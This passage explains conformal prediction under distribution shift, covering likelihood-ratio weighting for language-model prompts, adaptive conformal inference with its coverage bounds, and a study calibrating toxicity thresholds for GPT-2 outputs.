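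Over 10,000 trials, a failure rate of 7.9% is too far above 5% to be chance. The rate was 5.6% with the true ratios, so most of the excess came from estimating the ratios. But in the first experiment, the method failed in 6.7% of trials with the true ratios, also clearly above 5%. So 95% credibility falls slightly short of 95% confidence here even when the ratios are exact.

An estimated ratio can fail without any of the usual checks indicating a problem, as happened on Fashion-MNIST. The 6.5% failure rate came from a classifier given the model's probabilities for each type of clothing and summaries of how uncertain they were. When the classifier was given only the probabilities, the failure rate rose to 28.0%, although the effective sample size stayed near 80% of the calibration set.

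### Likelihood ratios for prompts

For a language model, the likelihood ratio would be the probability that users send a particular prompt divided by the probability that the examiner included it in the calibration set. Most prompts are unique, so nobody can estimate this ratio by counting. A classifier trained on the text can estimate it instead, but it may separate calibration questions from user prompts almost perfectly. If it does, nearly all the calibration questions get ratios close to zero and new prompts get very large ones, so the answer sets contain every possible answer.

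Lin and colleagues propose domain-shift-aware conformal prediction, which makes two changes. First, it converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning (384 numbers in their experiments), and trains the classifier on these embeddings. Second, it replaces the new prompt's ratio with the largest ratio in the calibration set, so that an unusual prompt can't make the threshold infinite. The method uses one threshold for the whole batch of deployment prompts. The analyst needs these prompts in advance, but not their correct answers.

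The second change gives up the exact guarantee of weighted conformal prediction. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus a weighted average of total variation distances, a bound much like that of Barber and colleagues for data that are not exchangeable. The loss in coverage is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar score distributions, but the analyst can't verify this without labels. The method also becomes more cautious when a few examples have most of the weight. The weight on the infinite score lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), where n_eff is the effective sample size. If n_eff is below 81, this weight can exceed 10%. When it does, a 90% target produces sets that contain every answer.

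In the experiment with 16 open models and 272 pairs of MMLU subjects, the method raised the median coverage of every model and made severe shortfalls less common. It helped most where ordinary conformal prediction had fallen furthest below 90%, and changed coverage little where it was already adequate. The answer sets grew modestly. Results were similar across three embedding models and three kinds of classifier.

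This is good evidence that the method adapts to the shift, but the main comparison was with unmodified conformal prediction, so it doesn't show how much better the weights are than choosing a higher threshold. The experiment also concerns the probabilities that models assign to answer options, not the confidence they state in words. If a company changes the model's temperature, as in Doula and Mühlhäuser's experiments, the prompts stay the same, so weights based on them can't help.

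### Adjusting the threshold as answers arrive

If someone learns the correct answer after each prediction, the threshold can respond to mistakes without any estimate of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working level αₜ, which the analyst updates after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which tends to widen the next interval. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

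After T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. If the working level falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, so the level rises again. If the level goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change is γ times the difference between the expected and actual number of misses, so that difference is bounded too.

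The bound becomes useful only after many predictions. With the settings above and α₁ = 0.1, it allows a miss rate of up to 28% over the first 1,000 predictions and 11.8% over the first 10,000. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the interval widths less stable.

The guarantee also places almost no limit on misses in any single period. Starting from a working level of 0.1, the method can miss up to 23 times in a row before the interval becomes infinite. It could make up for those misses later with intervals too wide to be useful. Gibbs and Candès prove that coverage is close to the target on average at a single step, but only if the shift is small and the data follow a particular kind of model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives short-term bounds under weaker assumptions, for a method that adapts to changes in the size of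 the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that also revises past prediction errors, and keeps the long-run guarantee because it leaves the update rule unchanged.

The method performed well in Gibbs and Candès's tests. In one, it predicted the volatility of 12 stocks with a 90% target, and coverage over two-year periods stayed about as steady as if misses had occurred independently 10% of the time. Intervals with a fixed level failed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. In a simulation of election night in 2020, with about 3,000 counties reporting from east to west, the fixed method lost coverage whenever reporting moved into a new time zone, while the adaptive method stayed near 90%.

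*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tests whether weighting prompts by similarity improves on this kind of updating. In one experiment, GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation. The scores were meant to exceed the threshold 10% of the time. In the period after each change in prompt type, they exceeded a fixed threshold 14.4% of the time. Updating with similarity weights reduced this to 9.5%, but so did unweighted updating with a longer window of past prompts. Across the study, the weights changed the result by at most about half a percentage point compared with unweighted updating at similar thresholds.

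The updates need a steady supply of correct answers, which elections and stock markets provide but most conversations with a chatbot don't. Gibbs and Candès leave open the case where these arrive late or in batches. A company could check a random sample of 50 chatbot answers a day and update after each one, but it would take 200 days to reach the 10,000 outcomes in the calculation above. The same labels could serve as a fresh calibration set. After 20 days the company would have 1,000 of them, enough for an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound on the error rate over that period if the errors are independent.
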